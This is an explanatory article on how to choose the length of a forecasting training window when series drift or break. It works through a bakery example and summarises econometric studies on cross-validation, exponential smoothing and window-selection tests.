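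Cointegrated series each wander without settling at any level but keep a stable relationship with one another, as interest rates on loans of similar length often do. Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, simulated two such series under four kinds of change in their relationship. With 10 observations since the change, the best window always included the maximum of 100 older observations, while including only four or five gave the largest errors. With 100 newer observations, the best number of older ones was between zero and three. The 10-observation result can't occur when the forecast is a mean and the noise variance is constant, because if including some older observations gives a larger error than including none, including more will too.

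Nocciola also looked at US interest rates from 1970 to 1987. The longest window did best when there were 20 observations after a break, and a window with two older observations did best when there were 80. But each of these comparisons used a single forecast, so the results could easily be due to chance.

### Several changes

After more than one change, the oldest data in a window may be the most useful. Suppose the rival reopens after 11 days and sales fall back to 101. On the first day back, the 7-day mean is 19 loaves too high, but the 30-day mean is only 7 too high because 19 of its counts date from before the rival closed. Three days later, the bias is 10.9 loaves for the 7-day window, 14.9 for the 14-day window and still 7.0 for the 30-day window. The 7-day window does not have the lowest expected error until the sixth day back.

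If the bakery is confident that the old level is back, it can do better by leaving out the 11 unusual days. Three days after the reopening, it could average the three new counts with the 16 from before the closure, which gives no bias and an error of σ²(1 + 1/19). No training window can do this, because its days must be consecutive.

Changes in the same direction have the opposite effect. If sales had risen from 101 to 110 loaves, stayed there for 11 days and then risen to 120, the 30-day mean would be 13.8 loaves too low three days later, compared with 5.7 for the 7-day mean. Pesaran and Timmermann note that a second break can also limit how much older data is worth keeping. If the level changes on two consecutive days, keeping one older observation may help while keeping two does harm.

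The formulas so far also assume that nothing changes between the last observation and the outcome. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann drop this assumption in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*. Their method uses the size and spacing of past breaks to estimate how likely new ones are and how large they might be. It forecast US Treasury bill rates better than the alternatives they tried.

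Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared a range of such models on 60 economic series. Breaks mattered for forecasting in the vast majority of the series, but no model was consistently best. The high share of series affected by breaks is compatible with the low rates that Boot and Pick report, because Boot and Pick counted ten-year windows, not whole series. A series with one damaging break in 50 years will be stable in most of its ten-year windows.

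## The best fixed length when change keeps coming

A forecaster who expects more changes but doesn't know when they will come needs a window length that does well on average. The best length depends almost entirely on the drift ratio q, which measures how fast the level moves relative to the noise.

### Deriving the best length

Suppose the bakery's true sales level moves a little every night. Each move is random, with mean zero and variance qσ², and is unrelated to earlier moves, so the level follows a random walk. The bakery sees only the daily counts, each of which is that day's level plus noise, and it still forecasts with the mean of the last N counts.

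The latest move, on the night before the forecast day, is missing from all N counts, so the forecast misses all of it. The move one night earlier is missing from N − 1 of the counts, so the forecast misses a share (N − 1)/N of it. Further back, the missed share falls steadily to 1/N. Because the moves are unrelated, the variances of the missed parts add up:

qσ² × (1² + 2² + … + N²)/N² = qσ²(N + 1)(2N + 1)/(6N)

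Adding this to the error in a stable period gives

mean squared forecast error = σ²[1 + 1/N + q(N + 1)(2N + 1)/(6N)]

The last term is close to q(N/3 + 1/2), so it grows with N while 1/N shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the length with the lowest error:

best N = √(1/2 + 3/q)

*Effects of drift and noise on the optimal sliding window size* (Tschumitschew and Klawonn, 2016) derives this result. It measures the error against the next day's level, which leaves out the next day's noise but doesn't change the best N. *Optimal Moving Average Estimation of Noisy Random Walks* (Haeri, Soleimani and Jerath, 2022) gives a shorter proof. *Old dog, new tricks* (Svetunkov and Petropoulos, 2017) credits a formula for the best length to the earlier *Some properties of a simple moving average* (1999).

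Solving for q gives q = 3/(N² − 1/2), so a 7-day window is best when q is about 0.062, a 14-day window when it is about 0.015 and a 30-day window when it is about 0.0033. With the bakery's noise variance of 20, the typical nightly moves are 1.1, 0.55 and 0.26 loaves. These are small next to daily noise of about 4.5 loaves, so even a 7-day window suits drift too small to notice from one day to the next. Using only the latest count is best once q exceeds 2.

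The best length is the same for any forecast horizon. Each extra day ahead adds a nightly move that no window can capture, which raises the error by qσ² whatever N is.

### Breaks instead of drift

The derivation uses only the variance of the nightly moves and the fact that they are unrelated. It therefore also covers a level that stays put on most nights and occasionally jumps. Suppose a shift of size Δ arrives every L days on average, and is equally likely to be up or down whatever happened before. The variance of the nightly change is then Δ²/L, so

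q = δ²/L

The recovery formula gives the same drift term as above when we spread the total extra squared error of one shift over L days.

Two windows have equal average error when the product of their lengths is 1/2 + 3/q, which makes the best length the geometric mean of the two. The 7-day and 14-day windows tie at L = 32.5δ², and the 7-day window is better if shifts come more often. The 14-day and 30-day windows tie at about L = 140δ², and the 30-day window is better if shifts are rarer.

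| Size of each shift | 7 days beats 14 if shifts come more often than every | 30 days beats 14 if shifts are rarer than every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 8 days | 35 days |
| 1σ | 32 days | 140 days |
| 3σ | 290 days | 1,260 days |
| 4.2σ (the rival's closure) | 590 days | 2,520 days |

If every shift were as large as the one when the rival closed, the 14-day window would be the best of the three for shifts 1.6 to 6.9 years apart. A bakery owner could plausibly judge from memory whether shifts fall within that range.

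Because q depends on the square of δ, rare large shifts can matter more than frequent small ones. One 3σ shift a year contributes as much to q as a 1σ shift every 41 days. Tschumitschew and Klawonn show a similar effect in simulations of a shifting level. When the typical step size was constant at 0.1 and the noise was 0.5, the best window had 9 observations. When the typical step size instead varied randomly around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best window had only 2, because the occasional large steps dominated the average.

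The equivalence fails if the direction of one shift depends on the direction of the previous one. Long windows do better than the formula implies if shifts tend to reverse, and worse if they tend to continue in the same direction.

### What a wrong length costs

Let r be the chosen length divided by the best one. The part of the error that depends on N is proportional to r + 1/r, so doubling or halving the best length raises this part by 25%. The whole error rises by much less, because most of it is noise that no window can remove.

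| Drift ratio q | Error, N = 7 | Error, N = 14 | Error, N = 30 | Lengths within 5% of the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.062 | 1.32σ² | 1.39σ² | 1.68σ² | 4 to 13 |
| 0.015 | 1.19σ² | 1.15σ² | 1.19σ² | 6 to 33 |
| 0.0033 | 1.15σ² | 1.09σ² | 1.07σ² | 10 to 98 |

The curve is flatter when drift is slow. A forecaster who thinks the best length is about 30 can use anything from 10 to 98 with little added error, but the range is narrower for one who needs about 7. Tschumitschew and Klawonn find the same pattern in simulated regressions. When drift was fast in one simulation, the best length was 3 and a window of 25 roughly doubled the error. In another simulation with very slow drift, the best length was 144 and small changes in length made little difference.

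The formula also fits quite well with an example in Nau's (2014) teaching notes, *Forecasting with moving averages*. Nau forecasts a series of 99 observations with moving averages of different lengths. The root mean squared errors are 121.8 for one term, 104.2 for three, 101.6 for five, 104.0 for nine and 118.0 for 19. Three and nine terms are almost tied, which implies a best length of √27, or about 5.2. The formula then predicts a typical error 21% higher with one term than with five, and 12% higher with 19 than with five. The actual differences are 20% and 16%. The long window may do worse than predicted because the series moves in rough cycles and so isn't a true random walk. Nau calls the difference between three, five and nine terms "hairsplitting" and suggests choosing among them on other grounds, such as how much the forecasts jump around.

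Because of this flatness, a selection method can work well without finding any particular length. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* guarantees that the selected window's loss approaches the lowest attainable loss as the data grow, and it does not assume that a true window length exists.

When q is very uncertain, choosing too long a window is riskier than choosing one that is too short. A 7-day window adds little error even if nothing changes, but the extra error from a long window keeps growing with q. At q = 0.25, the 30-day window has an error of 3.7σ², compared with 1.7σ² for the best window, which is four days.

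The drift ratio may also change over time. In one simulation, Tschumitschew and Klawonn let the noise level wander slowly. The best length was 45 observations at the start of the series and 17 for the average noise level, but using 17 throughout gave only slightly worse forecasts. When they let the speed of drift wander instead, a constant window of 289 observations gave rather poor forecasts in some periods.

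### Estimating the drift ratio

The forecaster needs an estimate of q, and day-to-day changes in sales are a poor source. If the level never moves, consecutive changes have a correlation of −0.5, because an unusually high count produces a rise followed by a fall. If the level drifts, the correlation is −1/(2 + q), which is −0.485 at q = 0.062. The standard error of this correlation is about 0.04 with a year of daily data, so the bakery couldn't tell a series that needs a 7-day window from one whose level never moves.

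Comparing longer stretches works better. Haeri and colleagues use the Allan variance, a measure that engineers developed for checking the stability of atomic clocks. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the mean of N consecutive counts and the mean of the N counts before them.
2. Square the difference between the two means.
3. Average these squares over the whole history and halve the result.

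The two means differ mostly because of noise when the blocks are short, and mostly because the level has moved when they are long. For a random walk plus noise, Haeri and colleagues prove that the Allan variance is lowest at exactly the length that minimises the forecast error. The bakery can calculate the Allan variance for every N and pick the N where it is lowest, without first estimating q or σ². In the paper's simulations, the difference between this choice and the true best length was negligible with a moderate amount of data. The method assumes that the level follows a random walk.

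### Regressions with drifting coefficients

Tschumitschew and Klawonn extend the formula to a regression with one predictor whose intercept and slope both follow random walks. They assume that the predictor runs through the same n evenly spaced values in every cycle, centred on zero, and that the coefficients change only between cycles. The best window, counted in cycles, is then

√(1/2 + 3V/C)

Here V is the estimation variance of a prediction fitted to a single cycle, and C is the variance of the change in the true relationship from one cycle to the next. Both depend on x, the predictor's value on the day of the forecast:

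V = σ²(1/n + x²/S), where S is the sum of the squared predictor values in a cycle

C = (variance of the intercept's change) + x² × (variance of the slope's change)

For the bakery, suppose a cycle is a week with seven temperatures, scaled to run from −1 on the coldest day to 1 on the hottest. If the intercept typically moves by one loaf a week and the slope never changes, the best window is 3.0 weeks for a day of average temperature. For the hottest day it is 5.3 weeks, because that prediction also depends on the slope, which takes more data to estimate. If the slope also typically moves by two loaves a week, the best window for the hottest day falls to 2.5 weeks, while the best window for an average day stays the same.

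Choosing a new window for every temperature would be impractical, so Tschumitschew and Klawonn suggest using the average of x² in the formula. Roughly the same argument applies to a model with p coefficients. The estimation variance is about pσ²/N, so the best window is about √(3p/q), where q now measures the drift in the relationship's predictions. At the same q, the best window for ten coefficients is about three times as long as for a mean.

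Vansteenberghe gives an example from a simulated economy in which the strength of inflation's response to economic conditions changes over time. Regression estimates of that strength were erratic with a window of 40 observations, while with 160 they were smooth but lagged far behind the changes. A window of 80 had the lowest error of the three.

### Smooth change and the two-thirds power

Inoue and colleagues assume instead that the coefficients follow a smooth curve over the sample. They prove that the best window then grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the total number of observations. The formula for the random walk doesn't contain T.

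One reason for the difference is that old data go out of date at different rates. Under a random walk, some moves cancel others, so the typical gap between today's level and the level N days ago grows with √N, and the squared error from drift grows with N. On a smooth curve, the level keeps moving in the same direction for a while, so the gap grows with N and the squared error with N².

Suppose the bakery's level rises by a steady g loaves a day. The counts in the window are on average (N + 1)/2 days older than the day of the forecast, so the forecast is too low by g(N + 1)/2. Minimising the total error gives

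N²(N + 1) = 2σ²/g²

With a steady trend of g = 0.2 loaves a day, the best window is 10 days. For long windows, the best length N is close to (2σ²/g²)^(1/3), so halving the speed of the trend makes the best window about 1.6 times as long. For a random walk, halving the typical nightly move doubles the best window.

The other reason is that Inoue and colleagues write each coefficient as a function of t/T, the position within the sample. When T grows, the same curve is spread over more observations, so the change per observation shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Putting g = c/T into the trend formula, for some constant c, makes the best N proportional to T^(2/3). With eight times as many observations of the same curve, the best window contains four times as many observations but covers half as much of the curve.

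This is useful for studying how an estimator behaves in large samples, but it doesn't mean the bakery should lengthen its window as its records accumulate. Another year of sales adds new changes and doesn't slow down the ones that matter now. The theorem also leaves the constant in front of T^(2/3) unknown, so Inoue and colleagues say the rate is not useful in practice. They propose selecting N from the data instead (see the section on choosing from past forecasts).

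*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* helps connect the two rules. In its result for prediction intervals, the best window grows as T^(2β/(2β + 1)), where β describes how smoothly the distribution changes. A β of 1 gives the two-thirds power. Rougher change means a lower β and a shorter window. For a random walk, β is about 1/2, which gives an exponent of 1/2. The formula √(3/q) gives the same exponent if q shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

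### Fading weights

A training window gives its oldest observation full weight and the one before it none. Nau argues that it makes more sense to reduce the weights gradually, since every past value has some relevance but newer ones have more. Exponential smoothing does this with a simple update:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest count − old forecast)

If the old forecast was 120, the count was 128 and α = 0.25, the new forecast is 122. Repeating the update gives the latest count a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on.

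A common way to match α to a window is by the average age of the data. This is (N + 1)/2 for a window and 1/α for exponential smoothing, so

α = 2/(N + 1)

That gives 0.25 for 7 days, 0.13 for 14 and 0.065 for 30. Noise then contributes the same amount, σ²/N, to both forecasts, and both lag equally far behind a steady trend. But under a random walk, the error from drift is 20% smaller with exponential smoothing at N = 7, and close to 25% smaller for long windows. The reduction comes from giving more weight to the newest counts, which already reflect most of the recent moves.

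The economist John Muth showed in 1960 that exponential smoothing, with the right α, is the optimal forecast for a random walk with normally distributed moves and noise. Milton Friedman had used exponentially fading weights to estimate how people judge their long-run income, and Muth asked what kind of series those weights would suit best.

QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, an online lecture, presents the result with the Kalman filter, a method for updating an estimate as observations arrive. Suppose the bakery's estimate of today's level, made before the doors open, has an error variance of Pσ². Today's count measures the same level with an error variance of σ². The best combination gives the count a weight of α = P/(P + 1), which reduces the error variance to σ²P/(P + 1). Overnight the level moves, which adds qσ². After many days these two effects balance:

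P = P/(P + 1) + q

For q = 0.062, the solution is P = 0.28, so the best α is 0.22 and the mean squared forecast error is σ²(1 + P), or 1.28σ². The best window, with N = 7, has an error of 1.32σ², which is 3% higher. Matching by average age would have given α = 0.25, and the error would still be 1.28σ² to two decimals.

The gap between the two methods narrows when drift is slower, from 1.7% where the best window is 14 days to 0.8% where it is 30 days. *Some properties of a simple moving average* finds that the gap is typically below 3% and suggests that this is why comparisons on real data have been inconclusive. Svetunkov and Petropoulos note that moving averages and exponential smoothing performed very similarly in the M-competition, a large forecasting contest in 1982. In their own test on 664 monthly series of drug sales, each 25 months long, the moving average did better than exponential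 smoothing. Real series needn't follow a random walk, and with so few months the estimate of α is imprecise, so a theoretical advantage of 3% or less can easily disappear.

One compromise between a sharp cut-off and a smooth fade is to combine a short and a long moving average, so that the weights drop in two steps. Boylan and Johnston (2003), in *Optimality and robustness of combinations of moving averages*, report that such combinations can be more accurate than a single average and are less affected by badly chosen lengths.

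### Weights for sudden change

Pesaran and colleagues derive the best weights for a random walk, as well as for a single break. When the sample is long, the random-walk weights are close to those of exponential smoothing. In a short sample with slow drift, the match can be poor, because exponential smoothing would still give noticeable weight to observations from before the sample began.

The weights for a single break are constant on either side of it. With m older observations, each newer one gets 1 + mδ² times the weight of each older one. If 100 days of data include a 2σ shift five days ago, each of the five new counts gets a weight of 19%, and each of the 95 old ones gets 0.05%. The error is 1.19σ², compared with 1.20σ² for the mean of the five new counts, 1.47σ² for the 7-day mean, and 1.46σ² for exponential smoothing with α = 0.22. Muth's result doesn't apply here because the forecaster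 knows when the break happened, and the random-walk model doesn't include that information.

With several breaks, the newest observations may not deserve the highest weight. Suppose the level was 0.5σ below today's for 30 days, then 1.5σ above it for 30 days, and has been at today's level for 40. The best weights are 1.36% for each of the oldest counts, 0.46% for each in the middle and 1.13% for each of the newest. The oldest counts are too low and the middle ones too high, so with these weights their biases almost cancel, and the forecast can average over all 100 days. Its error is 1.011σ², compared with 1.025σ² for the newest 40 days alone.

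Pesaran and colleagues also derive weights for forecasters who don't know the date of a break, assuming it was equally likely at any point in the sample. The weight of an observation i periods old is then roughly proportional to ln(T/i). In a sample of 100 days, the latest count gets about 4.5%, one from 10 days ago 2.3% and one from 50 days ago 0.7%. So the best weights decline gradually with age even when the change was sudden, because its date is uncertain. In a test on economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, these weights improved on equal weights by more than the other methods did. Forecasts based on estimated break dates did poorly.

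### Where any fixed length falls short

A fixed N is a compromise between the first few days after a shift, when a shorter window would be more accurate, and the stable period that follows, when a longer one would be. If a 3σ shift arrives every 146 days, q is 0.062 and the best fixed window is 7 days. Three days after a shift, that window's error is 4.08σ², compared with 1.33σ² for a 3-day window. A hundred days after a shift, its error is 1.14σ², compared with 1.01σ² for a 100-day window.

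The 7-day window's error averages 1.32σ² over the whole cycle. A forecaster who knew the date of each shift once it had happened, and used only the data since then, would have an average error of about 1.10σ². More than half of the remaining error above σ² comes from the first day at each new level, which no method based on past sales could have forecast.

With gradual drift at the same q, there is much less room to improve on the fixed window. The 7-day window's error is again 1.32σ², but even the optimal forecast has an error of 1.28σ². Two series can therefore have the same drift ratio and the same best fixed window, but changing the window's length at the right time greatly reduces the error only for the one with sudden shifts.

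## Choosing the length from past forecasts

The formulas for the best window require either the drift ratio or the date and size of the last change, which forecasters rarely know. They can instead check how well each window length would have forecast the recent past. Practitioners call this backtesting, and econometricians often call it cross-validation.

### A backtest, step by step

Suppose the bakery wants to choose between windows of 7, 14 and 30 days. The backtest has five steps:

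1. Reserve the last 60 days as a validation stretch.
2. For each of those days, calculate the mean of the 7, 14 and 30 counts up to the evening before.
3. Subtract each forecast from that day's sales and square the result.
4. Add up the squared errors for each window length.
5. Choose the length with the lowest total, and apply it to the latest counts to forecast tomorrow.

If the totals are 1,240 for 7 days, 1,250 for 14 and 1,260 for 30, the bakery chooses 7 days. The 7-day window's advantage over the 30-day window is 0.33 a day, which is tiny compared with a noise variance of 20.

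For a forecast h days ahead, the counts in step 2 must end h days before the outcome. Otherwise the backtest uses data that the forecaster wouldn't have had.

All the candidates must also forecast the same days. With 90 days of records, the bakery could test the 7-day mean on 83 days but the 30-day mean on only 60. The extra 23 days might be unusually quiet or noisy, which would typically shift the comparison by about 0.1σ², nearly the whole difference in expected error between the two windows in a stable series. Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, point out that when changes are small and the validation period varies with the candidate, noise alone determines the ranking in large samples.

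Pesaran and Timmermann propose a version that compares starting dates. Each candidate window keeps its starting date and grows over the validation period. With 100 observations and the last 25 used for validation, the candidate that starts at observation 40 forecasts observation 76 from observations 40 to 75, and observation 100 from observations 40 to 99. This suits a series with one or two breaks, where the forecaster mainly needs to know how far back the useful data go. Comparing fixed lengths makes more sense when the series keeps changing.

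### How long the validation stretch should be

The length of the validation period involves the same trade-off as the length of the training window. Pesaran and Timmermann warn that random variation dominates the ranking of methods if the period is too short, while a period that is too long favours methods that did well under older conditions.

The bakery can work out how serious the first problem is. In a stable series with independent, normally distributed noise, the 7-day mean's expected daily squared error is 0.11σ² higher than the 30-day mean's. Over 60 days, the measured average gap typically differs from this by about 0.07σ² through chance, so the 7-day mean has the lower measured error about one time in 20. Over 14 days, the typical difference is about 0.15σ², and the 7-day mean has the lower measured error more than one time in five. Windows of 14 and 30 days are harder to tell apart,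 and even over 60 days the 14-day mean has the lower measured error about one time in five. But choosing the 14-day mean by mistake adds only 0.04σ² to the expected daily squared error.

Now suppose the bakery validates on a full year, and the level shifted once by 3σ ten months ago. That shift added 69σ² more to the 30-day mean's total squared error than to the 7-day mean's. The 30-day mean's advantage on stable days adds up to only about 40σ² over the year, so the 7-day mean has the lower total error in the backtest. The 7-day mean is the right choice if the bakery can expect a similar shift every year. If the shift was a one-off, the bakery will keep using too short a window until the shift drops out of the validation stretch.

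A 60-day stretch could lead to the opposite mistake. It would probably contain no shift, so the bakery would choose 30 days even if a shift occurred every year. A stretch needs to contain several typical changes before its ranking is good evidence of how well a window handles them. Few series have records that long that are still relevant.

### Five methods compared

Pesaran and Timmermann compare five methods for a series that may have had a break:

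- **Post-break data only:** estimate when the last break happened and fit the model to the data since then.
- **Trade-off:** also estimate the size of the break, and calculate how many older observations are worth keeping.
- **Cross-validation:** choose the starting date with the lowest error over the validation stretch.
- **Weighted average:** average the forecasts from all the starting dates, with weights inversely proportional to their mean squared errors over the validation stretch.
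- **Equal average:** average the same forecasts with equal weights.

Cross-validation and the two averages work with or without an estimated break date. A forecaster who has an estimate considers only windows that start at or before the first observation after the break, because a later start would discard relevant data from after the break.

Each simulated series depended on its own previous value and on one predictor. Each setting had 5,000 runs, with samples of 100 or 200 observations and a break 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. The validation stretch was 25% of the sample, and the shortest window allowed was 10%. The table gives results for 100 observations and a break halfway. Each figure is the mean squared forecast error divided by the mean squared forecast error from using all the data. The predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 in the small break and from 1 to 2 in the large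 one. In the last column, only the standard deviation of the noise changes, rising from 1 to 4.

| Method | No break | Small break | Large break | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break data only | 1.017 | 0.862 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| Trade-off | 1.017 | 0.868 | 0.498 | 1.096 |
| Cross-validation, estimated date | 1.006 | 0.859 | 0.488 | 1.017 |
| Cross-validation, no date | 1.032 | 0.833 | 0.493 | 1.033 |
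| Weighted average, estimated date | 1.001 | 0.902 | 0.745 | 1.005 |
| Weighted average, no date | 1.014 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 1.023 |
| Equal average, estimated date | 1.002 | 0.894 | 0.690 | 1.007 |
| Equal average, no date | 1.030 | 0.825 | 0.546 | 1.039 |

When the data had no break, using all of it worked best, and the other methods added at most 3.2% to the error. Cross-validation without a break date did worst. Its windows averaged 82 observations, so it discarded an average of 18 useful ones.

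For the small break, the averages that don't rely on a break date performed best. The weighted average was best when the break came early, and the equal average was best when it came halfway or late. Small breaks are hard to date. When the true break came at observation 25, the average estimate was observation 16.

Large breaks are much easier to find, so methods that estimate the break date did better. Cross-validation with an estimated date was narrowly best for an early break, and using only post-break data was best for the other two timings. When the change was in the series' dependence on its own past, some form of cross-validation was best unless the break came late.

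When the sample had 100 observations and only the noise changed, no method improved on using all the data. The weighted average with an estimated break date came closest. Using only post-break data added as much as 21% to the error when the noise increased late in the sample.

Cross-validation also did badly after late breaks in the coefficients. For the large break at observation 75, its relative error was 0.56, compared with 0.40 when using only post-break data. Cross-validation did no better when given the true break date, so poor estimates of the date weren't the main reason. The validation stretch takes up the last 25 observations and the shortest window needs another 10, so the latest possible starting date is observation 65. Every candidate window therefore includes at least 10 observations from before the break, and a longer validation stretch would increase that number.

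Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that estimating the break date and then applying cross-validation is generally more robust. Their results support this for early and halfway breaks but not for late ones, where a forecaster has the most to gain from dropping old data. With two breaks and 100 observations, the best method again depended on what changed. Cross-validation or the equal average without a break date did best when the series' dependence on its own past changed, and post-break data did best when the predictor's coefficient changed.

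Anatolyev and Kitov (*Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, 2007) refine the trade-off method by giving every stable period its own weight, rather than keeping or dropping each older observation. They choose the weights that minimise the expected squared error. If the forecaster knows the breaks, this can only help, but estimating more quantities adds noise. In a later comparison by Inoue and colleagues, the method's typical error on one stable series of 200 observations was 42% higher than with all the data.

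### Matching a pilot forecast

Inoue and colleagues designed their own method for coefficients that change smoothly. It has three steps:

1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test finds no evidence of change, use all the data.
2. Otherwise, fit a pilot regression in which each coefficient follows a straight line over time. The end of the line is an estimate of today's coefficient. Cross-validation determines how much data to use for this fit.
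3. Make a forecast with each candidate window, and choose the window whose forecast is closest to the pilot's.

Ideally, the forecaster would choose the window whose forecast is closest to the one the true coefficients would give. These coefficients are unknown, so the forecaster uses estimates from the pilot regression instead. Inoue and colleagues prove that this substitution makes no difference in large samples if the pilot uses much more data than the window it helps to select.

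In the bakery's first example, the 7-day, 14-day and 30-day means were 121, 116 and 108 loaves. If the pilot estimate, from a straight line through recent sales, were 117, the bakery would choose 14 days because that mean is closest. With many candidate windows, one will often match the pilot almost exactly, and the final forecast will then have nearly the same error as the pilot.

The bakery could also use the pilot forecast directly, but straight-line fits can be erratic. In one simulation of a stable series, with 100 observations and forecasts two steps ahead, the typical error of a method that forecast from such fits was 3.2 times that of using all the data, compared with 1.08 times for the windows that Inoue and colleagues selected. Limiting the candidate windows also helps to prevent extreme forecasts. With 200 observations, their main version considers windows of about 51 to 137 observations.

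In simulations where the level changed gradually, following a straight line over 200 observations, the method reduced the typical error by 45% compared with using all the data. Cross-validation without a break date reduced it by 41%, and using only data since an estimated break reduced it by 34%. After a single break halfway through the sample, the three methods performed almost equally.

Inoue and colleagues then forecast US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014, comparing their method with a fixed window of 40 quarters. For next-quarter output growth, their method's typical error was usually 1.3% to 7.7% lower. But plain cross-validation beat their method in 20 of the 28 output-growth models that included an additional predictor, which means that much of the gain doesn't depend on the pilot regression. Their method did better than cross-validation in the three models that used only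 past growth.

Short-horizon inflation forecasts improved little. Inoue and colleagues suggest that the coefficients in these models were fairly stable, which would leave little for a better window to correct. Some long-horizon inflation forecasts improved more, by up to about 9% with the employment rate as a predictor.

During the recession from late 2007 to mid-2009, the method's errors for output growth were about 2% higher than the fixed window's in most models with an additional predictor, but 5.6% lower in the simplest autoregression. Inoue and colleagues attribute the weaker results to an outlier, which their method isn't designed to handle. Seven quarters are too few to judge how the method performs in recessions generally.

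In November 2026, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* extended the method to predictors that are common factors estimated from a large set of variables. Changing N then changes both the predictors and their coefficients. To account for this, the pilot fit also lets the links between the variables and the factors change linearly over time.

In simulations with 100 variables and 200 observations, when change was gradual, the method reduced the typical error by about 45% compared with using all the data. Treating the estimated factors as if they were observed reduced the error by about 35%. When nothing changed, the errors of both methods were within about 1% of the error from using all the data. The theory requires the window to be short compared with the number of variables, and the evidence so far comes only from simulations.

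### When the change is too small to detect reliably

Hirano and Wright study changes small enough that no test is certain to find them, even in a large sample. They do this by assuming that the changes shrink as the sample grows. The forecaster then remains uncertain about whether to use older data, however large the sample, which is closer to a real forecaster's position.

They also ran 5,000 simulations for each of several series. The table shows results for a mean forecast with 100 observations and independent noise. Each figure is the squared error beyond σ², as a percentage of σ². The first column of results comes from the formulas in earlier sections and assumes that the forecaster knows how the series changes.

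| Series | Best window by formula | Data since one estimated break | Cross-validation | Laplace cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 1σ shift at observation 25 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 1σ shift at observation 50 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 1σ shift at observation 75 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 16.7 |
| Random walk, q = 0.0025 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Random walk, q = 0.01 | 12.1 | 15.4 | 11.8 | 15.5 |

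Cross-validation was never far from the best window. It did relatively badly when nothing changed, more than quadrupling the avoidable error, although this added only 3.4% of σ² to the total error. The validation stretch was only 10 observations, 10% of the sample, so noise strongly influenced the choice of window. Estimating a break date worked better when there was a single break. When the level drifted instead, the single-break assumption was wrong and cross-validation did better.

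Laplace cross-validation is Hirano and Wright's attempt to reduce the noise. It averages all the candidate starting dates instead of choosing the one with the lowest error. The weight of each candidate is

exp(−(total squared error in the validation stretch)/(2σ²))

A candidate whose total is higher by 2σ² gets 37% as much weight. In the bakery's backtest, the totals were 1,240, 1,250 and 1,260, and σ² is about 20. The relative weights are therefore 1, 0.78 and 0.61, and the weighted average length is about 15 days. Ordinary cross-validation would choose 7 days based on a difference that is almost certainly noise.

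This averaging pulls the starting date towards the middle of the range, which helps when the backtest contains little information but hurts when the best window is very short. After the shift at observation 75, the Laplace version had more than twice the avoidable error of ordinary cross-validation.

The gains were small on real data. Hirano and Wright forecast 210 quarterly US series with simple autoregressions and compared each method with using all the data. On average, the typical error was 1.7% higher with ordinary cross-validation, 0.3% higher with the method of Inoue and colleagues, and 0.5% lower with the better Laplace version. Another method, which estimated the number of breaks, usually found none and so used all the data. It had the lowest error for 48% of the series, the largest share of any method.

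These results seem to conflict with the improvements that Inoue and colleagues report for output growth. Some of those improvements may come from using more data, because the comparison was with a 40-quarter window. A selection method tends to look more useful when the default window is a poor one.

### Revised data

Statistical agencies often revise economic figures for years after first publishing them. A backtest on today's figures therefore uses information that forecasters didn't have at the time, whatever the window length. When each forecast was made, the most recent observations had been through the least revision, and these make up a larger share of a short window. If first estimates are less accurate than revised ones, the backtest can make short windows look better than they would have been in practice.

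The solution is to use the figures as they stood on each forecast date, if they exist. Hirano and Wright did this for one measure of US consumer price inflation. For another measure, which leaves out food and energy, they had to use revised data because the official series didn't exist before 1996. For both measures, no method of choosing the window was best at every horizon. The Laplace version did better than ordinary cross-validation for forecasts three and four quarters ahead.

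### Reporting the best of many windows

Trying many windows and reporting only the best result can make a useless model look successful. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, measure this effect in simulations where neither of two models forecasts better than the other. A test at the 5% level should then find a significant difference in 5% of samples. With 200 observations, a researcher who tried every window from 30 to 170 and kept the most significant result would find one in 17.5% to 25.3% of samples, depending on the test. Even trying five windows raised the rate above 13%, and using a larger sample doesn't solve the problem.

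The usual test divides the average difference between the models' squared errors by its standard error. At the 5% level, the result is significant if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Rossi and Inoue calculate this statistic for every window from 15% to 85% of the sample, and offer two ways to combine the results:

- Take the largest absolute value and require it to exceed 2.75.
- Take the average of the absolute values and require it to exceed 1.74.

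These thresholds account for the search across windows. They apply when neither model is a special case of the other. Rossi and Inoue give separate thresholds for cases where one is.

Testing a single arbitrary window avoids the false positives but can miss real forecasting ability, especially if a model works for only part of the sample. Rossi and Inoue list exchange-rate studies with windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, and others with windows of 42 to 104 quarters. They re-examined two models with data from 1973 to 2008. With a 120-month window, the model based on how central banks set interest rates significantly beat a random walk for Canada and the UK. The model based on differences in interest rates did so for Canada and Italy.

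Rossi and Inoue found stronger evidence for both models when they searched across windows, even with the stricter thresholds. The models tended to do better with shorter windows, which may mean the relationships were unstable. But the tests correct only for the search over windows, so a researcher who also tries many countries and models can still find significant results by chance.

Rossi and Inoue's tests assess whether a model has forecasting ability and aren't meant to select N. Selecting N raises a similar problem, because the winning window's validation error usually understates its future error. The window won partly by luck, and the more candidates the forecaster tries, the more luck is likely to be involved.

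The bakery can get a fairer estimate by testing the whole selection procedure. Each morning in the test period, it would choose N using only the previous 60 days, forecast that day's sales, and record the squared error. The average of these errors includes the extra error from choosing N badly. Inoue and colleagues and Hirano and Wright both evaluate their methods on US data this way. If the procedure doesn't beat a constant 14-day window, the bakery has no good reason to keep re-selecting N.

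## Averaging forecasts from several windows

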